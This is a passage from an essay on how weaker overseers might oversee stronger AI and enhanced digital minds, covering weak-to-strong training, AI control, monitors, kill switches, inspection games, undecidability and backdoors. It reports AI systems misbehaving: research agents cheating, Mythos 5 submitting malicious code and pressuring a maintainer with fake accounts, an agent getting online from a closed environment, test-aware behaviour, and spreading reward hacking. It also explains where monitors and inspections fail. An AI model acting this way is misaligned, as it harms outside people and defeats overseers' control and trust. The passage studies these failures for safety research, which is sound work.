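On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when its training included an extra term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what an overseer needs to do. EleutherAI, a research group, later tested several variations and found that only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

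The student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a great deal from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof based on a simplified model of that earlier training and with tests on hundreds of partly trained models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits on this improvement to the teacher's errors and to training the student on the teacher's labels for so long that it starts to copy them.

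Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too easy. Their students had read a vast amount of human writing, which included examples of work at the level the experiment required. A superhuman mind may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It may also know people well enough to predict easily what its human teachers will say, including their errors, and learn to do that instead of learning what is true.

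AI systems have since done much better than human researchers on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The gap in this experiment was between two small models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding.

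When Wen and colleagues tested one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AIs doing the research also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. Another ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. The people in charge caught and disqualified these entries, but they understood the tasks and had the true answers.

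*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay that accompanied the 2023 experiments, estimates how large a gap, measured in the computing power used to train a model, these methods could cover together. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and another factor of 10 to 100 might come from judging being easier than doing. Debate and similar methods would need to supply a further factor of 10 to 100 to reach a total of about 10,000. The essay calls this total a "rough educated guess" and puts superintelligence more than ten billion times beyond human level.

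Some evidence supports the part about judging. When OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, an early AI assistant, its paid raters could judge answers better than they could write them. The difference was equivalent to training a model with 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

But the total assumes that the stronger mind cooperates. The essay calls using weak-to-strong training on questions nobody can check a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably know when its overseers were taking that leap, and would have strong reason to turn on them then. Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, doesn't see how overseers could become confident that such training works on a model that is plotting against them. Ansh suggests testing models in difficult fields where people can check the results, possibly including cryptography. But a plotting model might recognise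 those fields too, and behave well only in them.

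## What an overseer can have in place of greater intelligence

A prison governor doesn't have to be smarter than the prisoners, because the governor can search cells, lock doors, listen to complaints and call on a large staff. An overseer of smarter minds could have similar advantages, and some new ones, such as a direct view of what is happening inside those minds.

AI companies already rely on several substitutes for greater intelligence. In a typical design from the field of AI control, a trusted weaker model monitors a stronger, untrusted one and passes doubtful cases to people.

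### Seeing inside

Whoever controls a computer can read the numbers that make up a mind running on it, but understanding them is much harder. Most monitoring of language models therefore starts with the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which is easier to understand.

This went wrong in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified this by concluding, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions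 for AI coding assistants, which a human who uses such assistants would also have.

A monitor that reads this reasoning finds an innocent explanation in it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. When they replayed the AISI incident with several models, 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A monitor that relied on finding such reasoning would therefore have missed many of the attacks.

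Models may also be writing down less of what they think. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

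Anthropic's response is to examine the model's internal state rather than only its writing. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being inspected. One copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's internal state at some moment and describes it in ordinary words. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so leaving something important out of the description tends to lower the reward. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

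However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The person reading the descriptions can be far less capable than the model, because the translator does the harder work of producing them, much like the chess programs that Regan uses to catch cheats. But unlike those programs, which have no connection with the players, the translator begins as a copy of the model it describes. An overseer who relies on it has to hope that it hasn't inherited any flaws in the model.

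### The power to halt

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got online from a training environment that was supposed to be closed, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A smarter overseer wouldn't have helped much here, since the monitoring had already found the problem and what OpenAI needed was an automatic stop that worked.

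OpenAI has since described one, *Control Room*, a central system that tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so a model that managed to disable it would stop itself.

Being able to pause a program also partly makes up for an overseer's poor judgement. Suppose the harm a program might do is 1,000 times as bad as pausing it. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%, so the overseer can act on very weak suspicions and investigate afterwards. Pausing a person is much worse than pausing a program, so it would require stronger evidence.

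A mind thinking a thousand times faster than a human would experience 35 seconds as nearly ten hours, and one thinking a million times faster would experience it as more than a year. The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to act. Overseeing very fast minds would therefore require either a limit on their speed or a machine that halts them without waiting for a human decision.

A switch also has to reach every computer the mind runs on. Stan reports that experts doubt it can, because large models run across data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. The switch would not reach a copy on somebody else's hardware.

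### Limits on action

Barriers can prevent harm that nobody detects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in closed environments during research, and the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

But somebody has to build the barrier correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. This was an ordinary human mistake, but the models' abilities turned it into four break-ins.

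An overseer can also impose limits case by case, and this may require little understanding. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) had an agent cross a grid containing patches of lava. At each step the agent chose whether to act or ask, and a simulated human chose whether to trust it or step in. When the human stepped in, it picked a random move that avoided lava, without knowing where the agent was trying to go. The agent learned to ask when it was near lava, the human learned to step in there, and the pair reached the goal without an accident.

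So an overseer can prevent harm by knowing only what harm looks like. But this game doesn't let the human overrule an agent that chooses not to ask, so the result applies to a mind willing to cooperate.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) deal with an unwilling one. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores each according to its own preferences. Doing nothing, or some other safe default, is always among the options. Several weaker overseers then score the same actions on matters such as safety, and each action receives a penalty equal to the total amount by which its scores differ from those for doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

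agent's score − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. Here is an example with three options:

| Action | Agent's score | Overseers' penalty | Value if λ = 0 | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −38 |
| Modest plan | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no caution, the agent can carry out its bold plan. With a little caution, it has to settle for the modest one, and with a lot, it does nothing. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do or understand why it prefers the bold plan.

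The system adjusts λ after each action. If the target is a violation rate of 5%, each violation raises λ by 0.95 of a step and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05 of a step. One violation cancels out 19 harmless actions, so if violations come more often than one in 20, λ keeps rising until the agent can do very little. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate settles at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate.

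This guarantee limits only the average rate of violations. A 5% rate might be tolerable for careless code, but not if one of the violations is a coup. The system also has to find out after each action whether that action did any harm, and a subtle enough offender might hide it.

### Deterrence

Police catch only some criminals, and the fear of being caught restrains many others. Suppose a crime is worth 1 to someone who gets away with it, while someone who is caught gains nothing and suffers a penalty of 19. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected profit is

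0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

If a crime gains G when it goes undetected and brings a penalty P when it is caught, it is a losing bet whenever the chance of being caught is higher than G / (G + P). An overseer who misses 19 crimes out of 20 can therefore remove a purely self-interested person's motive to commit any, provided the penalty is at least 19 times the gain.

Intelligence still matters, because a cleverer criminal may face a smaller chance of being caught. If careful planning cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, the penalty has to rise from 19 to 99. The overseer can make up for a moderate disadvantage by raising penalties, as long as it can still impose harsher ones.

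A low chance of being caught deters a crime only if the penalty is large enough, and there may be no such penalty for the crimes that matter most in this debate. If taking control of a society is worth 1,000 to somebody and the worst available penalty is 100, the chance of being caught has to be at least 91% to deter them. An ordinary thief also remains at risk for years after the theft, but a successful usurper controls the police, so only the chance of being caught beforehand counts. Suppose a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of 19 are just enough to remove the expected profit from a crime worth 1. If four-fifths of that 5% came from later investigations, losing them would leave a 1% chance of being caught and an expected profit of 0.80.

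Deterrence also doesn't work on people who don't calculate this way, such as fanatics. Suppose ten people attempt an irreversible crime regardless of the penalty. Even if the overseer has a 95% chance of stopping each of them, far better than the 5% above, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Punishment can't undo such a crime, so the overseer has to rely on barriers and on catching people beforehand.

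### Surprise inspections

Economists and arms-control theorists study this sort of contest as an inspection game. A citizen chooses whether to obey a rule, and at the same time an overseer chooses whether to inspect. Suppose inspecting costs the overseer 1 and always stops a violation, while a violation that goes uninspected costs it 50. Using the same gain and penalty as before, the payoffs are:

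| | Overseer inspects | Overseer stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen obeys | Citizen 0, overseer −1 | Citizen 0, overseer 0 |
| Citizen breaks the rule | Citizen −19, overseer −1 | Citizen 1, overseer −50 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the overseer always inspected, the citizen would obey and the inspections would be wasted, but if the overseer never inspected, the citizen would break the rule. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The overseer inspects 5% of the time, so the citizen gains nothing by breaking the rule. The citizen breaks it 2% of the time, because at that rate the overseer's expected loss from not inspecting is 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as the loss from inspecting.

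Raising the penalty here makes the overseer inspect less but doesn't change how often the citizen breaks the rule. If the penalty goes from 19 to 99, the overseer needs to inspect only 1% of the time, and the citizen still breaks the rule 2% of the time, because that figure depends only on the overseer's costs.

The overseer does much better by committing in advance. If it publicly binds itself to inspect at random 6% of the time, breaking the rule has an expected payoff of 0.94 − 0.06 × 19 = −0.20, so a self-interested citizen obeys. The overseer then loses an average of 0.06 a round, compared with 1 in the stable outcome above. It is hard to keep inspecting when everybody has obeyed for years and each visit looks pointless. A simple machine that schedules inspections at random would be better at this than an ingenious official who keeps reconsidering whether to inspect.

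Inspections are especially good at finding violations that last. If an illegal workshop faces a 5% chance of a visit each day, it has a 0.6% chance of running for 100 days without one. But inspectors have to keep up with the people they inspect, which is hard if those people live a thousand times faster.

All these figures assume that an inspection finds any violation there is. If an enhanced person can hide a violation so well that only one inspection in five would find it, the overseer has to inspect at least 25% of the time to have the same 5% chance of catching it. If fewer than one inspection in 20 would find it, even constant inspection isn't enough.

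### When the inspected mind can tell

A surprise inspection also stops working if the other party recognises it. In October 2026, AISI reported that in replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement in one newer model, Opus 5.5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of some of their results because it recognised the simulations too often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

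Suppose a mind never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of tests and in 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave in 2% of tests but 9% of its ordinary work. If it suspected a test equally often in both, the two rates would match. So tests mislead an overseer when the mind can tell them from ordinary work. A mind that always suspected a test might even behave better all the time.

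This depends on what the mind thinks a test permits. In the replays, models that suspected a test of their *alignment* (whether they act as their developers intend) generally didn't attack. But Mythos 5 treated its belief that the targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation isn't real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

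Asking the mind what it would do isn't a reliable alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues rewound the incident to just before the attack and edited Mythos 5's notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more of this evidence, the model more often answered correctly, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when it carried on with its task, it attacked every time, even with 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

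An overseer can avoid the problem by examining records of real work, picked at random after the fact, because they contain no staged test to recognise. But whatever the overseer finds has already happened. With staged tests, tools like those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could at least show when a mind has recognised the test without saying so, so the overseer knows to discount the result.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

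Legislatures have long supervised agencies that know far more than they do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, responded to a common complaint that the US Congress neglected this job. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what an agency does, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did oversee agencies, and sensibly preferred to do so through fire alarms.

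Patrols spend much of their time on conduct that nobody objects to, and a patrol that samples a small share of an agency's decisions will miss most violations. Complaints direct the overseer's attention to the decisions that hurt somebody. They also reduce the expertise the overseer needs. A legislator who couldn't design a drug trial can still understand a patient who says the regulator ignored reports of a side effect, and can call the drug company and rival scientists to respond. An overseer has the same advantage when confirming a reported security hole instead of searching for one.

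Anthropic's search for break-ins shows what patrols involve when the subjects produce records faster than anyone can read them. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access during a hacking test, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. These were discovered in August only because Anthropic was gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

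Monitoring also takes computing power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how much of it a company may have to give up to monitor its own models.

Fire alarms take fewer resources, but they work only if the victims know they have been harmed. Somebody whose savings disappear will complain, but a voter whom an enhanced person has skilfully manipulated may be delighted with the result. When a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, nobody may think it worth reporting, and when it is permanent, the alarm comes too late. An enhanced person could also bury a true complaint under a million false ones written by copies. A small deposit, refunded if the complaint proves reasonable, would discourage this, but it would also discourage poor people with good complaints.

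Someone also has to respond to the alarms. Kerviel set off 93 of them. Congress can cut an agency's budget or rewrite its powers. Complaints to an overseer without such authority would achieve little.

### Numbers and shared blind spots

Several weak watchers can together catch most violations. If five watchers each catch 60% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only about 1% of violations (0.4^5) will get past all five. The group also raises more false alarms than a single watcher would. If each watcher wrongly flags 5% of innocent acts, the group will flag about 23% of them.

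Now suppose the watchers share a blind spot that covers 20% of violations. Each can still catch 60% overall by catching 75% of the violations outside it. Five of them together will then catch nearly all the violations outside the blind spot but none inside it, or about 80% in total. A thousand would also catch about 80%. But an offender who knows about the blind spot will commit every violation inside it, and the watchers will catch none.

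Current practice risks this problem. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. The monitor and the agent may then have learned the same mistakes from the same training, and they may also share preferences. When the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A monitor with that preference would be inclined to approve of whatever a copy of itself had done.

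Even watchers that start out with different weaknesses may come to share the same ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test each. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did it anyway. In teams, 33% did it in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

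Cheating then spread by example. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Watchers built from similar models could plausibly go wrong in the same two ways, although these agents were doing work rather than watching others do it. One badly worded instruction could mislead all the watchers, and each could learn from the others' decisions that a violation is acceptable. An overseer can reduce both risks by writing separate instructions for each watcher and collecting their verdicts before they see one another's.

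A watcher of a different kind may help more than another good one of the same kind. Suppose the five watchers above, who catch 80% of violations together, gain a sixth who catches only 30% but whose mistakes are independent of theirs. The total rises to 86%, which no number of additional watchers like the first five could reach. The sixth watcher can be the least intelligent of the group. It might be a person, a model from a rival company, or a simple program that counts how much data leaves the building.

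## Checking single acts and vouching for a whole mind

To say that an act is permitted is to make a claim about one case, while to say that a mind will never do anything prohibited is to make a claim about every case it will ever meet, including cases nobody has thought of. Most reasons for trusting weak verifiers, such as the success of proof assistants, concern single acts, but most of the fear of enhanced minds is about everything they might do later.

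Suppose a mind behaves well in all but one situation in a million. An overseer who tests it in 10,000 random situations has about a 1% chance of meeting a bad one. An overseer who checks each act as the mind proposes it doesn't have to search, because the bad situation will eventually turn up. But this overseer can never stop checking, and still has to recognise the bad act when it comes.

A single act is also hard to judge when a citizen asks to start a new mind or release a program onto a shared computer, because the harm depends on everything that mind or program will do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, for sufficiently complex systems, no method can always decide whether an action will cause harm. A rule about the act itself, such as a limit on the size of a payment, is much easier to check than a rule about everything that follows.

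### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, except properties that all programs have or that none has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to a general AI able to carry out any computation and concludes that no verifier could certify safe behaviour over every possible input.

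*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives an informal argument of the same kind. It starts with a checker that supposedly labels every program "safe" or "unsafe" without error. Somebody could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program does something forbidden if the answer is "safe" and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way.

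The argument applies to any checker, however intelligent, so it is a poor reason to want smarter overseers. It also shows a drawback of openness. Bostrom and Shulman suggest making an inspector's code public so that everyone can verify how it works, but a suspect could then practise on a copy of the inspector.

Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real mind has a fixed amount, so an overseer with enough computing power could in principle check every state the mind could be in. But a memory of n bits has 2^n states. Just 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, have 2 × 10^90 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Doubling the overseer's computing power would let it handle only one more bit of memory. Shortcuts exist for some minds, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a 2026 proof that the general problem is NP-hard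 even for feed-forward networks, in which information never loops back.

### Minds built so that overseers can check them

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that answers either "safe" or "I can't tell". An overseer can refuse any program that gets the second answer, which would give citizens a reason to build programs that pass. Some honest citizens would still have safe programs refused because, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out, any fixed rules of proof rich enough for the job leave some true claims about safety unprovable.

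Rice's theorem also doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is moral or contained. This removes one proof that deciding is impossible, but it doesn't supply a method for doing so.

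An overseer can sometimes get a guarantee about every future case without understanding the mind at all. Suppose a mind can make payments only through a gate, a ten-line program that adds up the day's payments and blocks any that would take the total above 1,000 coins. By examining only the gate, an inspector can prove that no mind behind it will ever pay out more than that in a day. The proof fails if the mind has another way to make payments, and the gate doesn't stop the mind from spending 900 coins on a bribe.

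The same approach can work for minds that change themselves. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof that the change preserves some property. If the system starts with that property, it will still have it after a million changes, so checking each change is enough to guarantee the property in the future. But somebody has to state the property exactly, and nobody can do that for "harmless".

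### The Löbian obstacle

A result in logic gives the advocates of stronger overseers a better argument. Ada, an imagined digital person, acts only when she can prove that an act is safe. She wants to create a successor, Ben, who follows the same rules of proof but is much better at finding proofs. She can't predict what he will do, so she has to reason about him in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, according to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment.

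Ada wants to argue that everything Ben does is safe, because he acts only when he has a proof of safety and everything he proves is true. But Ben uses the same rules of proof as she does, so she would have to prove that everything she can prove is true, and the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why she can't.

Take any claim, such as "this poison is harmless". Suppose Ada could prove that if the claim has a proof, then it is true. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, this poison is harmless". S refers to itself, and logicians have a standard way to write such sentences.

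1. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone can confirm this by checking the proof, so Ada's rules can also prove that S has a proof.
2. S itself states that if S has a proof, the poison is harmless. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that the poison is harmless.
3. Ada has assumed that if this claim has a proof, it is true. So the poison is harmless.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, the poison is harmless. But that is exactly what S states, so Ada has just proved S.
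5. S therefore has a proof, and so the poison is harmless.

Ada has "proved" this without knowing anything about the poison, and she could do the same for any other claim. So if her rules are consistent, she can't use them to prove that everything they prove is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this problem the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They were interested in proof because testing leaves a small risk each time a mind changes, and these risks add up, as they do over repeated rounds of oversight. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step if their axioms are true.

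The obstacle does support the view that certifiers must be stronger. If Ada accepts an axiom that Ben lacks, she may be able to prove that all his conclusions are true. Ben could vouch in this way only for someone weaker than himself, and two equals couldn't vouch for each other.

But "stronger" here refers to axioms, and a mind can have stronger axioms without being smarter. Set theory is strong enough to prove that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true. A slow clerk who accepts set theory can check that proof, while a genius who accepts only arithmetic cannot prove the same thing. An overseer can become stronger in this sense by adopting another axiom that it has good reason to believe.

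The obstacle also does not affect checking individual proofs. If Ben shows Ada his proof that a particular act is safe, she can follow each step and so prove it herself. She needs to trust his reasoning in general only if he acts without showing her a proof.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but said they had only partly solved the underlying puzzles. Trusting a successor without a reason also causes problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its future self to do it.

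The obstacle also concerns reasoners who insist on proof, which people rarely do. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. They define trust as one agent not modifying another when given the chance. They sketch proofs that certain agents trust their later selves, though one proof relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They say such theorems are far from giving practical advice. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the standard logics of knowledge and belief so that the obstacle doesn't arise.

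### Hidden behaviour

Overseers may also have to judge a mind that comes with no proofs, using only tests and whatever they can read inside it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such checks can fail completely. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but it contains a hidden backdoor, so the company could secretly sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

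The theorem has two versions. If an examiner can only query the model, somebody can hide a backdoor in any model so well that no efficient examiner will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the examiner can read the whole model and its training data, a backdoor can still be undetectable, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain fairly simple training methods. Both versions assume that some mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard to solve in practice.

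A smarter examiner has an advantage only if it is smart enough to break the cryptography, so modestly enhancing the overseers wouldn't help. The theorem concerns backdoors that somebody plants on purpose, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary brains, or faithful copies of them, contain undetectable ones. The danger is greater with a company that sells enhancements or a person skilled enough to redesign their own mind.

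Some hidden behaviour is easier to uncover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger by repeating the training. In tests on four language models, the defender could learn every backdoor that worked well for the attacker. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who modifies the model directly.

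### Flagging one case

An overseer who can't rule out backdoors in a whole model might still catch one when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but on hardly any other input. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

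The defender can win easily if the function is a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input. It only has to count the questions on the input's path, and it doesn't need to know what the tree is for. To change the answer for one input and almost no others, the attacker usually has to single that input out with a long series of questions. Random inputs rarely take such long paths. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one in a million leads through 30 or more questions, so a very long path is suspicious.

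But Christiano and colleagues also show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can reliably win when the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size. So checking a single case can be too hard even when it is easier than clearing a whole model.

Even the successful defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A mind that plans to misbehave can choose its moment, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their analogy with an AI that cooperates only while it is in training. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a mind reached its answer, as counting the questions does, because these might reveal the step where the mind works out whether it is in training, but they have few examples of such defences so far.

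In this game, the defender has no rule for determining which answers are right and can only look for signs of tampering. An overseer with an exact rule, such as a payment limit, has a much easier job, because any payment above the limit breaks the rule regardless of what produced it.

### Removing what nobody can detect

An overseer might remove a backdoor without finding it, much as you can wash germs off your hands without seeing them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods build on an older idea in computer science.

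Suppose a machine multiplies whole numbers by 37 and keeps the last two digits. You can add and subtract but not multiply. You want the answer for 12, and you worry that somebody has tampered with that case. So you pick a random number, say 58, and enter 58 and 12 + 58 = 70. The machine returns 46 and 90. Subtracting gives 44, which is the right answer for 12, since 37 × 12 = 444.

Each question is equally likely to be about any number from 0 to 99 (you drop the hundreds when adding), so the tamperer can't have prepared for it. If the machine is wrong about 15% of numbers, both answers will be right at least 70% of the time. You can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

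Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work when the right answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain other simple functions. Some of their methods clean up one answer at a time, and others produce a whole clean model. They call their evidence preliminary. Most questions an overseer cares about don't have this structure. For example, nobody knows how to split "is this speech manipulative?" into random questions whose answers combine in a known way.

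Producing a clean version of a person's whole mind would mean replacing that person. Correcting single answers is less drastic, and it might let an overseer use an enhanced adviser it didn't trust, as long as the adviser answered most random questions correctly. But a person, unlike the machine, might notice that two questions were related and adjust their lies, so the overseer would have to ask each question of a copy of the adviser that hadn't heard the other.

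### Who should build a treaty bot

This matters most when the mind being vouched for will have power over others. One example is Bostrom and Shulman's "treaty bot", software that would enforce a treaty between rivals. They suggest that the weaker party could build it and the stronger party could inspect it, which would make a hidden flaw less likely.

Imagine two towns of digital persons. Northside's citizens have enhanced themselves heavily and Southside's haven't. The towns agree to draw no more than 50 megawatts each, which limits how many minds each can run and how fast. A bot will read both meters and cut off any town that exceeds the limit.

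If Northside builds the bot, Southside is in the same position as the bank with its loan model. So Southside writes the program, which reads each meter at the start of every minute. Northside hasn't hidden anything in it. But when Northside's engineers inspect the program, they realise that their town could draw 200 megawatts for most of each minute if it dropped back to 50 for each reading, and they have no reason to mention this.

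So if the weaker party builds the bot, the stronger can't plant flaws in it, but can still find flaws and keep quiet about them. Southside might do better with a simpler enforcer, such as a fuse that blows above 50 megawatts.

In another arrangement, proof-carrying code, Northside writes the program and proves that it meets Southside's specification. Southside then only has to get the specification right and make sure the meters are accurate.

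Suppose the treaty also forbids each town from manipulating the other's voters. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would have to be at least as capable as a human. A bot enforcing this ban would have to recognise manipulation by minds much cleverer than Southside's. Southside can't build such a bot, nor can it write an exact statement for Northside to prove. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that countries instead design their AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. Southside would then have to vouch for every agent that Northside used.

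Southside's best option may be to let Northside build the bot but give the bot no power to punish. The bot would report suspected violations with its evidence, and a court drawn from both towns would judge each report. A hidden flaw could still make the bot ignore Northside's crimes, and the bot might fabricate evidence against Southside. But the court would only have to test each accusation, not decide whether to trust the bot's whole mind. This arrangement protects Southside against false accusations much better than it protects Southside's voters against manipulation.

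## Governing enhanced digital persons with overseers who never lead

Nobody can vouch for everything a much stronger mind will do, so weaker overseers have to judge its acts one at a time. To see how far a society could rely on this, imagine a city of a million people, some biological and some digital. A thousand of the digital ones have enhanced themselves far beyond everyone else. None of the city's officials, judges or jurors is enhanced.

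### The city's rules

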